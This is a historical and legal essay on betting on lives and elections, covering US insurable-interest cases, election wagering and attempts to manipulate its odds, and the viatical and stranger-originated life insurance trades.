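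Zelizer (1981), in *The price and value of children*, treats the dispute as a sign that the meaning of childhood was changing. Nineteenth-century parents could openly value a child for its earnings, but by the early twentieth century people increasingly saw children as beyond price. Long's speech fits this reading. He defended the payout as money for a decent burial, which a grieving parent of a priceless child would want, and never as compensation for the child's lost wages.

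### Warnock v. Davis: a stranger's stake in an early death

*Warnock v. Davis*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1881, involved investors rather than parents. On 27 February 1872 Henry Grosser, a 27-year-old tanner in Kentucky, applied for a $5,000 policy on his own life. The same day he signed an agreement with the Scioto Trust Association, an Ohio firm, which would pay all the premiums and collect nine-tenths of the money when he died. Grosser paid the association a $6 fee and annual dues of $2.50, and promised to keep it informed of his address. He died eighteen months later. The association collected the $5,000 and gave his widow $500, less some fees, and the administrator of his estate sued for the rest.

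Justice Stephen Field ruled for the estate. He defined an insurable interest as a reasonable expectation of benefit from the insured person's continued life, arising from a debt, blood or marriage. The benefit need not be financial, he reasoned, because natural affection protected a life more effectively than anything else. Without such an interest, the holder gained from an early death, and such policies had "a tendency to create a desire for the event". They were therefore void on grounds of public policy, even where no statute forbade them.

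The association's lawyers relied on the fact that Grosser had insured himself and then transferred the policy. Field thought this made no difference. If strangers who could not buy a policy directly could get one by assignment, anyone could evade the rule by promising to pay the premiums. Field knew that New York's highest court disagreed, but he followed the courts of Massachusetts and Indiana. In the Indiana case, a man who had missed his second premium had sold a $3,000 policy to a stranger for $20.

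Field did not treat the agreement as a fraud. He let the association recover what it had advanced, with interest, and made it give up the rest. Like the cap in the 1774 Act, this remedy took away the stranger's profit from the death and left the loan intact. Although Field was very hostile to the trade, he cited no murder by a policy buyer, only the temptation to commit one. It is therefore doubtful that such buyers commonly put bounties on the people they had insured, as Library of Congress (2012) staff have written.

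The same account describes another remedy, from Elizur Wright, a reformer who was horrified by the sale of old policies to strangers. Many people sold because a policy became worthless if they stopped paying premiums. Wright pressed for non-forfeiture rules, which let policyholders keep some of the value they had paid for. Massachusetts passed such a law in 1861, and from 1880 it required insurers to offer cash for a forfeited policy, so an owner who needed money could get it from the insurer instead of selling to a stranger.

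### Grigsby v. Russell: selling a valid policy

In 1892 the U.S. Supreme Court called it settled law that anyone claiming under a life policy must have an insurable interest, but by 1911 the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a policy could be sold to a stranger. Two followed the strict rule in *Warnock*, and one allowed such sales.

The buyer had a much more sympathetic case in *Grigsby v. Russell*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1911. John Burchard had paid two premiums on his own policy and was late with the third when he needed money for an operation. He sold the policy to a Dr Grigsby, who had no insurable interest in his life, for $100 and a promise to pay the later premiums. After Burchard died, both Grigsby and the estate claimed the insurance money. The appeals court, following *Warnock*, allowed Grigsby only what he had spent.

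Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, reversed that decision. He accepted that a policy bought by a stranger gives the buyer "a sinister counter interest in having the life come to an end", but noted that every beneficiary has some such interest. He mentioned Wainewright, an English writer suspected of poisoning a relative for insurance money. Holmes reasoned that the danger grows if every unscrupulous person is free to bet on any life. Requiring an interest at the outset limits the holders to "a roughly selected class of persons" who are less likely to kill than criminals at large.

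Holmes asked whether the owner of a valid policy could sell it. He argued that life insurance had become a form of investment and "self-compelled saving", so policies should have the ordinary characteristics of property as far as safety allowed. Bankruptcy law already let a trustee with no interest in the debtor's life take over a policy. If Burchard could have sold only to relatives and creditors, his policy would have been worth much less when he needed the money. A valid policy also stayed in force after the holder's interest in the life ended, which was already the rule in the English case of *Dalby*. Martin quotes Holmes's remark that the law has "no universal cynic fear" of people who profit by a death.

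But he did not count a sale as the honest sale of a valid contract if a person with an insurable interest had lent his name to a stranger "as a cloak to what is, in its inception, a wager". Grosser had done this by taking out the policy so that the association could have it. The U.S. Supreme Court could therefore distinguish *Warnock* without overruling it, and treat the broader language in its earlier opinions as comment on a question it had never directly decided.

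Field's objection still has force. After the sale, Grigsby stood to gain from Burchard's death just as a stranger with a new policy on his life would have. The best reply is that Burchard chose his buyer and could refuse anyone he feared, but nothing in the ruling stopped Grigsby from reselling the policy to someone else. Holmes accepted this risk because he thought the owner's right to sell mattered more.

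The limit is also hard to apply, since it depends on what people intended when the policy began. In *Finnie v. Walker*, a later and fairly clear case, one judge would have let Finnie sell the policy he already owned but treated four others as void wagers, because the insurer had delivered them straight to the buyers, who paid the first premiums. A cautious buyer could avoid that mistake by having the insured person pay the premiums for a while. *Grigsby* later became the legal foundation for viatical settlements.

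### Which arguments won

Fear of murder produced the only lasting rule, which applied to strangers who take out a policy on someone's life rather than to everyone who profits from a death. Legislators and judges evidently thought that widows' need for the money outweighed the occasional killing, and the number of murders did not decide the rule's scope. Long reminded the Massachusetts committee that a man in Connecticut had just been killed for his insurance, and that a woman in Cambridge was serving a life sentence for killing her husband for his, yet nobody proposed abolishing life insurance for adults.

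Critics had said that life insurance would discourage saving, but by 1911 Holmes was arguing that people should be allowed to sell their policies partly because insurance made them save. The religious objections faded without anyone refuting them, as insurers adopted the language of duty and providence and more families came to know a widow who had needed the insurance money.

Later critics complained mostly about cost. In *Savings Bank Insurance*, Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer and future Supreme Court justice, attacked industrial insurance for its "appalling waste" rather than for endangering children. By 1905 about two-thirds of all life policies were tontines, in which policyholders who survived and kept paying for ten to twenty years shared a fund that others had forfeited by dying or dropping out. Millions of respectable households therefore gained a little if strangers died. New York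 banned these policies in 1907, after an inquiry into extravagance, lobbying and the treatment of policyholders.

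## Election betting in the United States before 1940

Popes tried to stop election betting long before any American state did. In sixteenth-century Rome, brokers took bets on which cardinal would become pope and on how long the conclave, the closed meeting that elects him, would last. According to *Betting on the Papal Election in Sixteenth-Century Rome* (Hunt 2015), the papacy objected because betting started rumours that the cardinals had already chosen someone, brokers used illicit means to learn the conclave's secrets, and the Church was trying to reform popular morals. *Historical Political Futures Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf 2008) quotes a Venetian ambassador who observed in 1549 that the cardinals' attendants were partnering with merchants in the wagers.

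The historian John Hunt told Connecticut Public (2015), a radio network, that extra guards, oaths of silence and the torture of a few offenders did not stop leaks from the conclave. According to New Advent, a Catholic reference site, Gregory XIV forbade all bets on the election of a pope, the length of his reign or the creation of cardinals in March 1591, on pain of excommunication. Open betting disappeared after 1592. Hunt found that brokers had spread false reports to shift the betting, though he thinks churchmen exaggerated the effect on the election. Ordinary Romans also learned something from the betting about what was going on inside the conclave.

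### Bets as campaign advertising

Americans bet on elections from the first years of the republic, often to promote a candidate as well as to win money. A candidate's friends offered wagers in the local newspaper to show their confidence. Some of these offers were bluster, but in October 1832 John Nevitt of Mississippi bet $960 on Andrew Jackson's re-election, more than twice what he paid his plantation manager for a year. Martin Van Buren, running for governor of New York in 1828, told an ally to bet on Kentucky, Indiana and Illinois, adding "don't forget to bet all you can". According to press reports, more than $6 million changed hands in New York over the 1844 presidential race.

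The parties accused each other of corrupting elections through betting. In 1840 Van Buren's supporters claimed that British gold was paying for bets and votes on the other side. After the 1844 election the Whigs said that gamblers backing James Polk had committed voting fraud and paid for it with their winnings. These complaints weren't always sincere. In December 1838 Governor Joseph Ritner of Pennsylvania condemned election betting as the "most pernicious species of gambling", but that August a newspaper that supported him had offered to bet $10,000 that he would win.

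### What the law did to bettors

American judges started from English rulings, which enforced many ordinary wagers but not one between two voters on their own election. In *Bunn v. Riker* (1809), a New York Supreme Court judge thought an election wager void partly because settling it might force a court to inquire whether the winner had been validly elected. In *Brush v. Keeler* (1830), the same court also refused to enforce a bet made after the voting, relying on Chief Justice Kent's principle that gambling on elections threatened their purity.

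Justice Greene of the Iowa Supreme Court gave fuller reasons in an 1848 case. Ransom and McDonald had bet a cap on the vote for governor and picked it out in David's shop, on the understanding that the loser would pay. McDonald won and took the cap, and David sued Ransom for the price. Greene held the bet void and treated David as a party to it, but sent the case back because Ransom might have made a new promise to pay after the result. Greene wrote that betting wasted time and money and often caused domestic distress. He thought election bets were worse because they brought in illegal votes, led people to vote against their own judgement, and tempted anyone who bet after the polls closed to interfere with the count. He gave no example of an election in which this had happened.

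In *Gregory v. King* (1871), the Illinois Supreme Court applied the rule to a bet on the presidential vote in another state. It also refused to help a bettor recover his money if the person holding the stakes had paid the wrong man. The objection went beyond a general dislike of gambling. Texas judges enforced bets on horse races, the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas explained in 1886, but the state's penal code made it a crime to bet on an election.

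Many legislatures punished the bettors too. *The Maryland Code* of 1860 set a fine of $50 to $500. In Iowa, anyone who recorded election bets or sold election pools faced a $1,000 fine, a year in jail or both, and the attorney general's office interpreted the law to cover any election bet. A local newspaper remarked that a year in jail would be a harsh penalty for betting a cigar on the election of a township constable. Nevada banned election betting in 1919 on the ground that it could influence results, according to Banning, who writes about the state's history.

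Some states also took away the bettor's vote. New York's constitution still does so, in a section headed *Persons excluded from the right of suffrage*, which applies the same penalty to people who buy or sell votes. Peterson (1912), in *Corrupt Practices Legislation in Iowa*, explains that partisans bet to encourage their own side and attract undecided voters, but that a bet could also hide a bribe. For example, someone who wants a man to vote against Smith bets the man $10 that he will vote for Smith. The man votes against Smith and collects. Kentucky specifically prohibited such bets.

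Disqualifying bettors from voting makes sense against a disguised bribe, since it cancels the vote the briber bought. It does much less about the danger that worried Greene. Suppose a voter will collect $100 if a candidate wins, and has a one in 10,000 chance of casting the deciding vote. Voting for the candidate adds one cent to the expected value of the bet. A party boss who will collect $20,000, and can raise the candidate's chance from 50 to 60 per cent by bringing in illegal votes, gains $2,000. The rule takes away only the boss's own vote. It also led some people to bet with an opponent in order to get him disqualified, which New Jersey had to prohibit.

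Officials sometimes enforced these laws. In *State v. Snider* (1890), West Virginia judges upheld fines of $51 each on two men who had bet a dollar on a governor's race several days after the vote but before anyone had declared the result. In *Commonwealth v. Kirk* (Court of Appeals of Kentucky, 1843), prosecutors had indicted a man for betting a horse that a candidate for the legislature would not get 650 votes. But such cases did little to discourage the custom. *How the American Public Perceived Electoral Competition in the States* (Perez 2022) quotes a 1912 newspaper's remark that a visitor from Mars would be astonished to learn that every state forbade election betting. Peterson reports that, according to critics, election laws in general were weak because all parties broke them and prosecutors often owed their jobs to the winners. He thought a clear law still deterred the average citizen,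 even without many prosecutions.

Wisconsin has barred bettors from voting since 1849. Kremer (2026) reports in *State law bans betting on elections* that the chair of the state's elections commission could not recall any ballot being challenged on this ground in her ten years there. Arizona, however, enforced its own law in March 2026, when its attorney general charged the exchange Kalshi with election wagering.

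### The New York market

After the Civil War, organised betting moved increasingly to New York City, where pool halls ran it at first. Bettors bought shares in a common pot, and the odds depended on how much money each candidate had attracted by the end. Bettors had staked $4 million on the disputed presidential election of 1876 when John Morrissey, the leading pool seller and an active Democrat, cancelled the pools and returned the money minus his commission. The resulting anger helped push the state legislature to outlaw pool-selling in its next session.

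In the 1880s the betting moved to the Curb Exchange, where brokers traded shares in the street, and to the big Broadway hotels. Republicans favoured the Fifth Avenue Hotel and Democrats the Hoffman House next door. A betting commissioner matched the two sides, held their stakes and took 5 per cent of the winnings. If he trusted the bettors, he accepted signed notes instead of stakes. The Economist's *Betting markets are useful when politics is chaotic* (2024) quotes Rhode and Strumpf on the crowds in the financial district, where brokers called out odds "as if trading securities".

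A cable of 3 November 1916, reprinted in New Zealand and now in Papers Past's *American Election*, put the odds at 10 to 7 on the Republican, Charles Evans Hughes, against President Woodrow Wilson. A Hughes backer therefore risked $10 to win $7, or $6.65 after commission. Before commission, this is like paying 59 cents for an event contract that pays $1. KUNC (2012) quotes Rhode and Strumpf's finding that the Times, the Sun and the World printed betting odds almost every day from early October in the presidential races of 1896, 1900, 1904, 1916 and 1924.

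Around 1900, newspapers also printed bettors' names and stakes. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, matched 72 of these men to the 1900 census. Bankers and brokers made up 44 per cent of them, against 0.6 per cent of the city's male workers, and none had the kind of manual job that most of those workers did. Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic machine, supposedly kept a special fund for betting. Its leader, Richard Croker, publicly backed William Jennings Bryan in 1900 against his own preferences. The state constitution barred anyone who bet on an election from voting in it, but these men evidently didn't mind newspapers publicizing their bets.

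Betting peaked in 1916, when bettors wagered more than $165 million in 2002 dollars, over twice what the campaigns spent. Hughes, the betting favourite, had signed the Hart-Agnew Act of 1908 against professional bookmaking when he was governor. The act was aimed mainly at horse racing, but it also hurt election betting for several years. Commissioners charged more and rewrote their contracts as private memoranda between "friends". Betting revived once the authorities lost interest.

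### How well the odds forecast elections

*Historical Presidential Betting Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2004), which first made these markets widely known among economists, uses odds and betting volumes from several thousand newspaper articles covering 1868 to 1940. According to its longer abstract, reprinted in Good Authority's *Political Markets, 1868-1940* (2008), only one candidate whom the betting clearly favoured a month before the election lost. That candidate was Hughes, in 1916. According to The Spokesman-Review's *100 years ago in Spokane*, the New York betting still favoured him at 10 to 8 on election morning, although some bettors in Spokane narrowly preferred Wilson.

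One miss in 15 elections is a good record, particularly without scientific polls. But it is weaker evidence of accuracy in close races, because an election with roughly even odds doesn't count as a miss whoever wins. State forecasts are a harder test. Perez examined odds for 1896 from the Ullman brothers, New York bookmakers. A month before the vote, they had the right winner in 72 per cent of the states and were wrong in twelve, some of which they had rated as ties.

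Rhode and Strumpf's 2006 study used a wider sample of 3,701 daily prices from 52 races for president, governor and mayor. Roughly four-fifths of the prices favoured the eventual winner. Candidates priced above 70 cents almost always won and those below 30 cents almost always lost, so the odds understated favourites' chances. A bettor who backed the favourite for governor or mayor would have made money on average, even after commission, which would not happen in a fully efficient market. Forecasts that also took into account a candidate's party and whether he already held the office were more accurate than the odds alone, so bettors were neglecting public information.

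### Why the market disappeared

Formal election betting in New York had largely disappeared by 1944. Rhode and Strumpf attribute this partly to the rise of scientific polling. In 1936 George Gallup and two other pollsters correctly predicted Franklin Roosevelt's re-election from small representative samples, while the magazine *Literary Digest*, which had mailed out millions of postcards, predicted a Republican win. Polls gave newspapers a regular forecast that didn't raise the moral objections betting did. Rhode and Strumpf counted New York Times articles matching four search terms in presidential election years.

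| Search term | 1916 | 1920 | 1924 | 1928 | 1932 | 1936 | 1940 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street betting odds | 13 | 11 | 47 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Election betting | 21 | 8 | 14 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| *Literary Digest* poll | 3 | 10 | 28 | 22 | 142 | 116 | 5 | 5 |
| Gallup poll | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 81 | 66 |

The last drop in coverage, between 1936 and 1940, fits this explanation well. But the larger drop, between 1924 and 1928, came before Gallup's polls, when the unscientific *Digest* poll was already getting plenty of space. Polls also explain newspapers' loss of interest better than gamblers'. People bet on horses even though tipsters publish predictions, and a poll gives bettors something new to argue about.

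The timing of legal betting on horse races is more suggestive. New York legalised it at the track in 1939, and gamblers who had waited all year for an election could now bet several times in an afternoon. High wartime taxes probably left Wall Street traders with less to gamble, and Tammany, once a dependable source of bets on Democrats, went bankrupt in 1943.

Brokers also worried about Wall Street's reputation, Rhode told Romer in *The Strange History Of Betting On Elections*, and did not want the public to think of everything they did as gambling. In 1912 the Curb's association threatened to suspend members who bet on elections, and in 1924 both it and the New York Stock Exchange passed rules against election betting. The exchanges argued that they spread useful risks, while gambling only created risks. Rhode and Strumpf note that election bets could in principle spread risks too, as hedges,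 but in practice bettors seem to have backed the candidates they liked. The rules alone didn't end the market. Its biggest year was 1916, four years after the first warning, and specialist betting firms near the exchanges carried on through the 1920s.

The legal bans explain the decline even less well. Many states had outlawed election betting by the late 1840s, yet it flourished for decades afterwards. Stricter enforcement explains more of it. Fiorello La Guardia, mayor of New York from 1934, cracked down on illegal gambling, and by 1944 raids on brokers' offices had made betting commissioners hard to find in the financial district. John Doyle, the leading commissioner, had retired and died by then. Another, Sam Boston, quit after a close associate was murdered.

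The bans probably mattered most afterwards, because no legal business could replace the commissioners. Election betting declined in Britain too. A trader who had lost money on the 1931 election escaped his debts by pleading the Gaming Act, and the London Stock Exchange banned dealings in election results. By 1950 little public election betting remained. But British bookmakers could legally take it up again, and in 1963 Ladbroke's accepted bets on the next Conservative leader. Political betting the following year came to about £1 million, even though Britain had opinion polls by then. Americans had no comparable public market until the University of Iowa opened a small one in 1988.

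### Did anyone manage to rig the price?

People would have the most reason to distort the odds if voters reacted to them. In 1916 Democrats complained that money was being sent to Wall Street to lengthen Wilson's odds and so put off farmers in upstate New York, who didn't want their neighbours to find out they had voted for a loser. Perez found that turnout in 1896 rose by as much as 6 per cent in states where the betting pointed to a close race and fell by 1 to 6 per cent where it pointed to an easy win. The odds may not have caused these changes, since voters could have formed the same expectations without reading them.

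Rhode and Strumpf looked for accusations of price manipulation in the New York newspapers and found 46. Nineteen were accusations that partisans had bet heavily to move the odds. The others concerned fake bets between friends, or bluffs, which were offers that the bettor withdrew when someone accepted. Democrats bluffed often enough that the practice was known as the "Old Tammany Trick". Neither bluffs nor fake bets had much effect on prices.

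The heavy betting did move prices. When newspapers accused Republicans of manipulating a presidential race, the Democrat's price fell by about 2 cents that day and recovered by the next. When they accused Democrats, the Democrat's price rose by about 12 cents over two days and then fell sharply. In the full sample, which includes state and city races, the price was still above its earlier range five days after an alleged Democratic attack. Half of the alleged heavy-betting attacks took place within four days of the election, so some of these distortions could have lasted until people voted. The evidence is indirect, because an accusation doesn't prove that an attack took place and some of the price changes may have reflected real news.

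Rhode and Strumpf had better data for 2004 because the Dublin exchange TradeSports gave them a record of every trade over six weeks. On the afternoon of 15 October, a single investor sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price dropped from 54 to 10 within minutes. The price returned to its normal range three minutes after the selling stopped. A smaller attack in September lowered the price by 13 points, and the effect lasted about 45 minutes.

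The October seller would have lost more than 10 per cent by buying the contracts back at once. But the attack cost only about $20,000 and got wide press coverage, including in the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. The attack was good value if the seller wanted publicity for John Kerry, Bush's opponent.

The best evidence comes from trades that one of the two economists made himself. During the 2000 campaign he traded in the Iowa market 11 times, about ten days apart. He chose the candidate by a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index, so election news could not explain the resulting price changes. He traded late in the evening, when fewer people were watching, to give the distortion the best chance of lasting. The trades totalled $3,116, about 2 per cent of the market's total volume.

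On average the price rose 4 per cent in the first half hour. Other traders undid half of the increase within two hours and all of it within twelve. Iowa ran two linked markets, one on who would win the popular vote and one on the candidates' shares of it. When he traded in only one, the price in the other hardly moved, apparently because other traders did not take his orders as a sign that he knew something. When he traded in both, as an insider might, the effect lasted about a day.

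The effects of trades made in the second half of the campaign also lasted about a day, although more money was in the market by then. Rhode and Strumpf suggest that newer, less experienced traders may have been easier to fool. A distortion of that length would matter most the day before an election. The experiment used isolated trades, so it doesn't show what someone could achieve by buying every day until the polls closed.

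## Buying the life insurance of dying people, from the 1980s

The *Grigsby* ruling of 1911 let a sick man sell his life insurance to his doctor, but such sales stayed rare and private for almost eighty years. The sociologist Sarah Quinn, in *The Inversion of Morals in Markets* (2006), found no company set up to buy policies before 1989. She reconstructed the trade from 247 newspaper articles and ten interviews, mostly with people who worked in it. Nearly all the interviewees credited its early success to AIDS.

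In a viatical settlement, an investor buys a terminally ill person's life insurance policy for less than its face value, the sum the insurer will pay at death, and takes over the premiums. The name comes from *viaticum*, the Latin word for a traveller's provisions and later for the communion given to the dying.

### The sale from each side

A young man with AIDS in the early 1990s might have a $100,000 life insurance policy. He is too ill to work and needs money for rent while he is alive. If he drops the policy he gets little or nothing, because it has built up hardly any cash value. His insurer may offer to advance part of the payout, but typically only if he has less than a year to live (Albert 1999, *The Future of Death Futures*). An investor offers him $70,000 within a few weeks.

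Many people were in his position. Miriam Albert, who teaches law to business students, cites a 1992 survey in which more than half of people with AIDS lived on less than $12,000 a year. A study from the same period put the average medical bill between infection and death at $119,000. One of Quinn's interviewees recalled that the early sellers were mostly gay white men with fairly good jobs and insurance, whose beneficiaries were parents, siblings or partners. Few of these men would leave widows or orphans, the dependents nineteenth-century salesmen had talked about to make life insurance respectable.

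The investor who pays $70,000 makes $30,000 whenever the seller dies, so the yearly return depends on how long the seller lives. If the seller dies after t years, the yearly return before premiums is (100/70)^(1/t) − 1. The last column below assumes premiums of $2,000 a year.

| Years until the seller dies | Yearly return before premiums | Profit after premiums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9% | $28,000 |
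| 2 | 19.5% | $26,000 |
| 5 | 7.4% | $20,000 |
| 10 | 3.6% | $10,000 |
| 20 | 1.8% | −$10,000 |
| 30 | 1.2% | −$30,000 |

Buyers therefore set their prices by life expectancy. Martin reports typical offers of about 80 per cent of face value to someone with less than six months to live, and no more than 50 per cent to someone with two years or longer. A buyer who paid 80 per cent and collected after exactly six months would gain 25 per cent, equivalent to 56 per cent a year, but a typical investor could expect only about 15 per cent. Premiums, commissions and the chance that the doctors were wrong explain some of the gap, but it is wide enough to support the complaint that sellers got too little.

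### Sellers who did not die on time

In the mid-1990s doctors began treating HIV with several drugs at once. The death rate from HIV fell by 25 per cent between 1995 and 1996 and by another 45 per cent the next year. In July 1996 Dignity Partners, one of the best-known buyers, announced that it would stop buying policies from people with AIDS, and its share price fell from about $4.69 to $1.38. Other firms cut their offers to people with AIDS or turned to sellers with cancer or heart disease.

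People who had already sold their policies now had a stranger waiting for them to die. Kendall Morrison, a New Yorker with AIDS, sold his policies in 1993 to an investor in Michigan. Five years later the investor threatened to sue the broker because Morrison was still alive. "I've never felt like anybody wanted me dead before," Morrison said. One buyer's family wrote to a *Los Angeles Times* advice column that they hated having to keep checking whether someone had died so that their father could get his money.

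Some sellers lived longer than anyone had estimated. Sean Strub sold his policy for $400,000, according to GMHC, a New York AIDS organisation, and used the money to start *POZ*, a magazine for people with HIV. Some three decades later he appeared in *Cashing Out*, a 2025 documentary by Matt Nadel. PinkNews' *Jaw-dropping new documentary sheds light on controversial industry* (2025) reports that Nadel had planned a "dad-bashing doc" after discovering that his father had invested in the trade. The film's stories are first-hand, but Weinberger and Katz disclose in *Viatical settlements, life settlements and accelerated death benefit riders* that the industry's trade association helped sponsor the film.

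### Cash for the sick, or a bet against them

Michael Sandel attacked the trade in *The New Republic* in 1998. He argued that an investor in viaticals, unlike other investors, must hope for a particular person's early death, and he called the contracts "bets against life that coarsen the culture and make death a commodity". Defenders can answer that many respectable parties gain from early deaths, including heirs and companies that sell annuities, which pay an income until the customer dies. But an annuity company has thousands of customers and no reason to care about any one of them, whereas Morrison's investor had put money on one man and knew that he was still alive.

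The stronger reply is that the sick wanted the money. Bill Freeman of the National Association of People with AIDS called it a simple transaction that let people live with dignity, and said "No one is getting hurt here." One buyer admitted finding the business "a bit ghoulish and exploitative" at first, but then reasoned that nobody was forcing the customers.

Critics doubted how free the choice was. Quinn retells the story of a man named Mills, who sold a $250,000 policy for $100,000 and died the next year with his debts paid. His widow said he had been able to die with dignity. He had also given up $150,000 that she would otherwise have received, less any premiums he would have had to pay. Ruth Finkelstein, then GMHC's policy director, told CNN in 1992 that it was a scandal for a country to accept that seriously ill people would become paupers. Quinn adds that the trade's defenders treated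 the cost of dying as unavoidable, and never asked whether a bank should be allowed to foreclose on a dying woman who had no policy to sell. This is a good argument for better public support but a poor one for banning the sales, since a ban would have left Mills in debt and without the $100,000.

Some regulators feared that impatient investors would take matters into their own hands, as one of Quinn's interviewees put it, and kill sellers for the payout. No such killing seems to be on record, and Quinn describes harassment and threats of lawsuits but no murder. That is only modest evidence that none happened, because a hastened death would be easy to miss in a man already dying of AIDS.

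Investors also had less to gain from killing a seller than the payout suggests, because he would die anyway and killing him would only bring the payment forward. To an investor who could earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere, getting $100,000 one year early is worth about $9,000 plus the premiums saved. The new drugs raised that figure by prolonging sellers' lives. The death of someone who would otherwise live another twenty years is worth about $85,000 to the same investor, so investors had the most to gain from killing the healthiest sellers.

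### Licences, a tax break and a fight over investors

State insurance regulators first addressed how sellers were treated. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states draft common rules, wrote model rules on licences for buyers, disclosure to sellers and minimum payments. By early 1999, Albert counted 24 states that regulated policy purchases and eight more that were considering it.

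Minimum payments were controversial. *Regulating Viatical Settlements*, a law review note, called payments to people with AIDS disturbingly low and argued for carefully drafted minimums. Careful drafting matters because the price a buyer can pay depends on how long the seller will live. A buyer who wants 15 per cent a year, ignoring premiums, can pay about $87,000 for a $100,000 policy if the seller will die in one year, but only about $50,000 if the seller will live for five. A flat minimum of $70,000 would help the first seller and leave the second without a buyer.

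In 1996 Congress encouraged the trade by exempting terminally and chronically ill people from income tax on the sale of their policies, provided that the buyer was licensed in the seller's state. The exemption let sellers keep more of the money and gave firms a reason to seek licences.

Investors had less protection. Life Partners, a Texas firm that claimed more than half the market, sold shares in policies through about 500 commissioned agents, mostly financial planners. An investor could put in as little as $650 and own 3 per cent of a policy. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, sued because the firm had not registered these shares as securities or made the required disclosures. The trial judge sided with the SEC and, according to the SEC's *Litigation Release No. 14849* (1996), blocked the firm's attempt to resume sales under revised procedures.

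The firm won on appeal in *Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) v. Life Partners, Incorporated* (1996), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Under an older Supreme Court test, an investment contract is a security if investors put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The majority reasoned that once an investor had bought a share, the profit depended mainly on when the seller died, which Life Partners could not affect. The firm had also argued that registration would lower the prices paid to dying people and cause fatal delays. The trial judge had noted that two years of SEC investigation produced no complaint from any investor, patient or insurer. The SEC replied that disclosure rules exist to prevent abuses.

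Later events favoured the SEC. Investors can't examine a stranger's medical records, so they rely on the promoter's estimate of when the stranger will die. In the table above, an investor can expect 19.5 per cent a year if the seller is predicted to die in two years, but gets 7.4 per cent if the seller lives for five. Mutual Benefits, a Florida company, took more than $1 billion from about 29,000 investors before the SEC sued to stop it in 2004, accusing it of misleading them about life expectancies. In 2005 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Atlanta, held that its contracts were securities. *Your Death*, a 2008 law review note on Wall Street's interest in the trade, explains that the judges counted the promoter's work before the sale, such as choosing and pricing policies, as well as its work afterwards. In 2012 the SEC sued Life Partners again, this time for misleading its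 own shareholders about its practice of underestimating how long sellers would live.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, agreed with the Eleventh Circuit in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Barry* (2025), a case against sales agents who had sold fractions of policies for Pacific West Capital Group. By August 2026 the case was on the docket of the U.S. Supreme Court, which could settle the disagreement with the 1996 decision.

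### From the dying to the old

As fewer people died of AIDS, the firms began buying policies from people over 65 who no longer wanted them, in sales called life settlements. The average policy grew from about $80,000 to more than $1 million, and the sellers' average life expectancy rose from under two years to eleven or twelve. Sellers got between 6 and 40 per cent of face value. By one industry estimate, investors bought policies with a face value of about $10 billion in 2004.

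Viatical firms had defended their trade by saying that they were helping desperate people, but life settlement firms told Quinn that their business was respectable because the sellers were not desperate. They also pointed out that large funds now pooled policies as numbered accounts, so no individual was waiting for a particular person to die. "There are no ghouls in business today," one of them told her. Pooling weakens the reason to want any one person dead, but it does not address Sandel's complaint that the trade makes death a commodity.

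Insurance companies objected more as the policies got bigger, though in the 1980s they had lobbied states to widen the definition of insurable interest so that employers could insure ordinary workers. By the 2000s they were lobbying for stricter rules, because investors had started to create new policies as well as buy old ones.

### Policies created for investors

In stranger-originated life insurance, an agent persuades an older person to take out a large policy, often by promising two years' free cover and perhaps some cash. A lender pays the premiums. After two years the insurer generally loses the right to cancel the policy over false statements in the application, and the policy passes to investors.

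The Georgia Supreme Court described one such arrangement in *Wilmington Trust, National Association v. Ameritas Life Insurance Corp*, a 2026 case about a $6 million policy on Jacqueline Leone of Miami. A firm called Peachtree set up a trust in her name to own the policy, using a standard form that nobody could alter. The trust held $10. An agent told the insurer that the trustee was the Leones' accountant and trusted adviser, but the trustee later testified that he had never met or spoken to her. Barclays Bank lent the trust about $375,000 for the premiums, and the trust assigned the policy to the bank on the day the insurer issued it.

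Leone's husband would receive something only if she died within two years, and Peachtree had calculated a 98.7 per cent chance that she would live longer than that. When the loan fell due in 2009, the trust could not repay it, and a Peachtree company took the policy for about $442,000. There is no evidence that her family received anything from this or later sales. Leone died in 2022, and the insurer refused to pay.

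These schemes could also hurt the person who agreed to take part. Silver (2011), in *The big ugly business of death*, retells the case of Bruce Porter, aged 81, who bought a $6 million policy to resell it. His health improved and he found no buyer, which left him with overdue premiums of $25,000 a month and a $650,000 loan that he had personally guaranteed.

The courts had to decide whether such policies were wagers by strangers or sales by willing owners, a distinction Justice Holmes had drawn in *Grigsby*. New York's highest court sided with the owners in *Kramer v Phoenix Life Ins. Co* (2010). Arthur Kramer, a prominent lawyer, had taken out policies worth $56.2 million through trusts for his children, who immediately assigned their interests to investors. After he died, his widow claimed the money. The judges held, by five votes to two, that state law let people insure their own lives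 and transfer the policies immediately, even if they had never meant to protect anyone. They relied on a sentence added to the statute in 1991 that permitted "immediate transfer or assignment".

Judge Robert Smith, in dissent, thought legislators had meant only to confirm the ordinary right to sell a policy. He wrote that a stranger pays the premiums only if he believes the insured will die sooner than the insurer thinks. Such a policy, he argued, protects nobody and lets a bettor who has better medical information than the insurer "pick an insurance company's pocket". His objection applied even where there was no risk of murder.

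The ruling mattered less than it might have, because a New York law passed in 2009 and in force from May 2010 had already prohibited arranging new policies for the benefit of someone with no insurable interest. The law also generally made owners wait two years before selling. The life insurers' trade body, quoted in A.M. Best's *ACLI Blasts New York Court Decision Allowing STOLI Transactions* (2010), said that the *Kramer* decision went against three centuries of rulings on wagers over human life, and that 29 states had laws against such policies.

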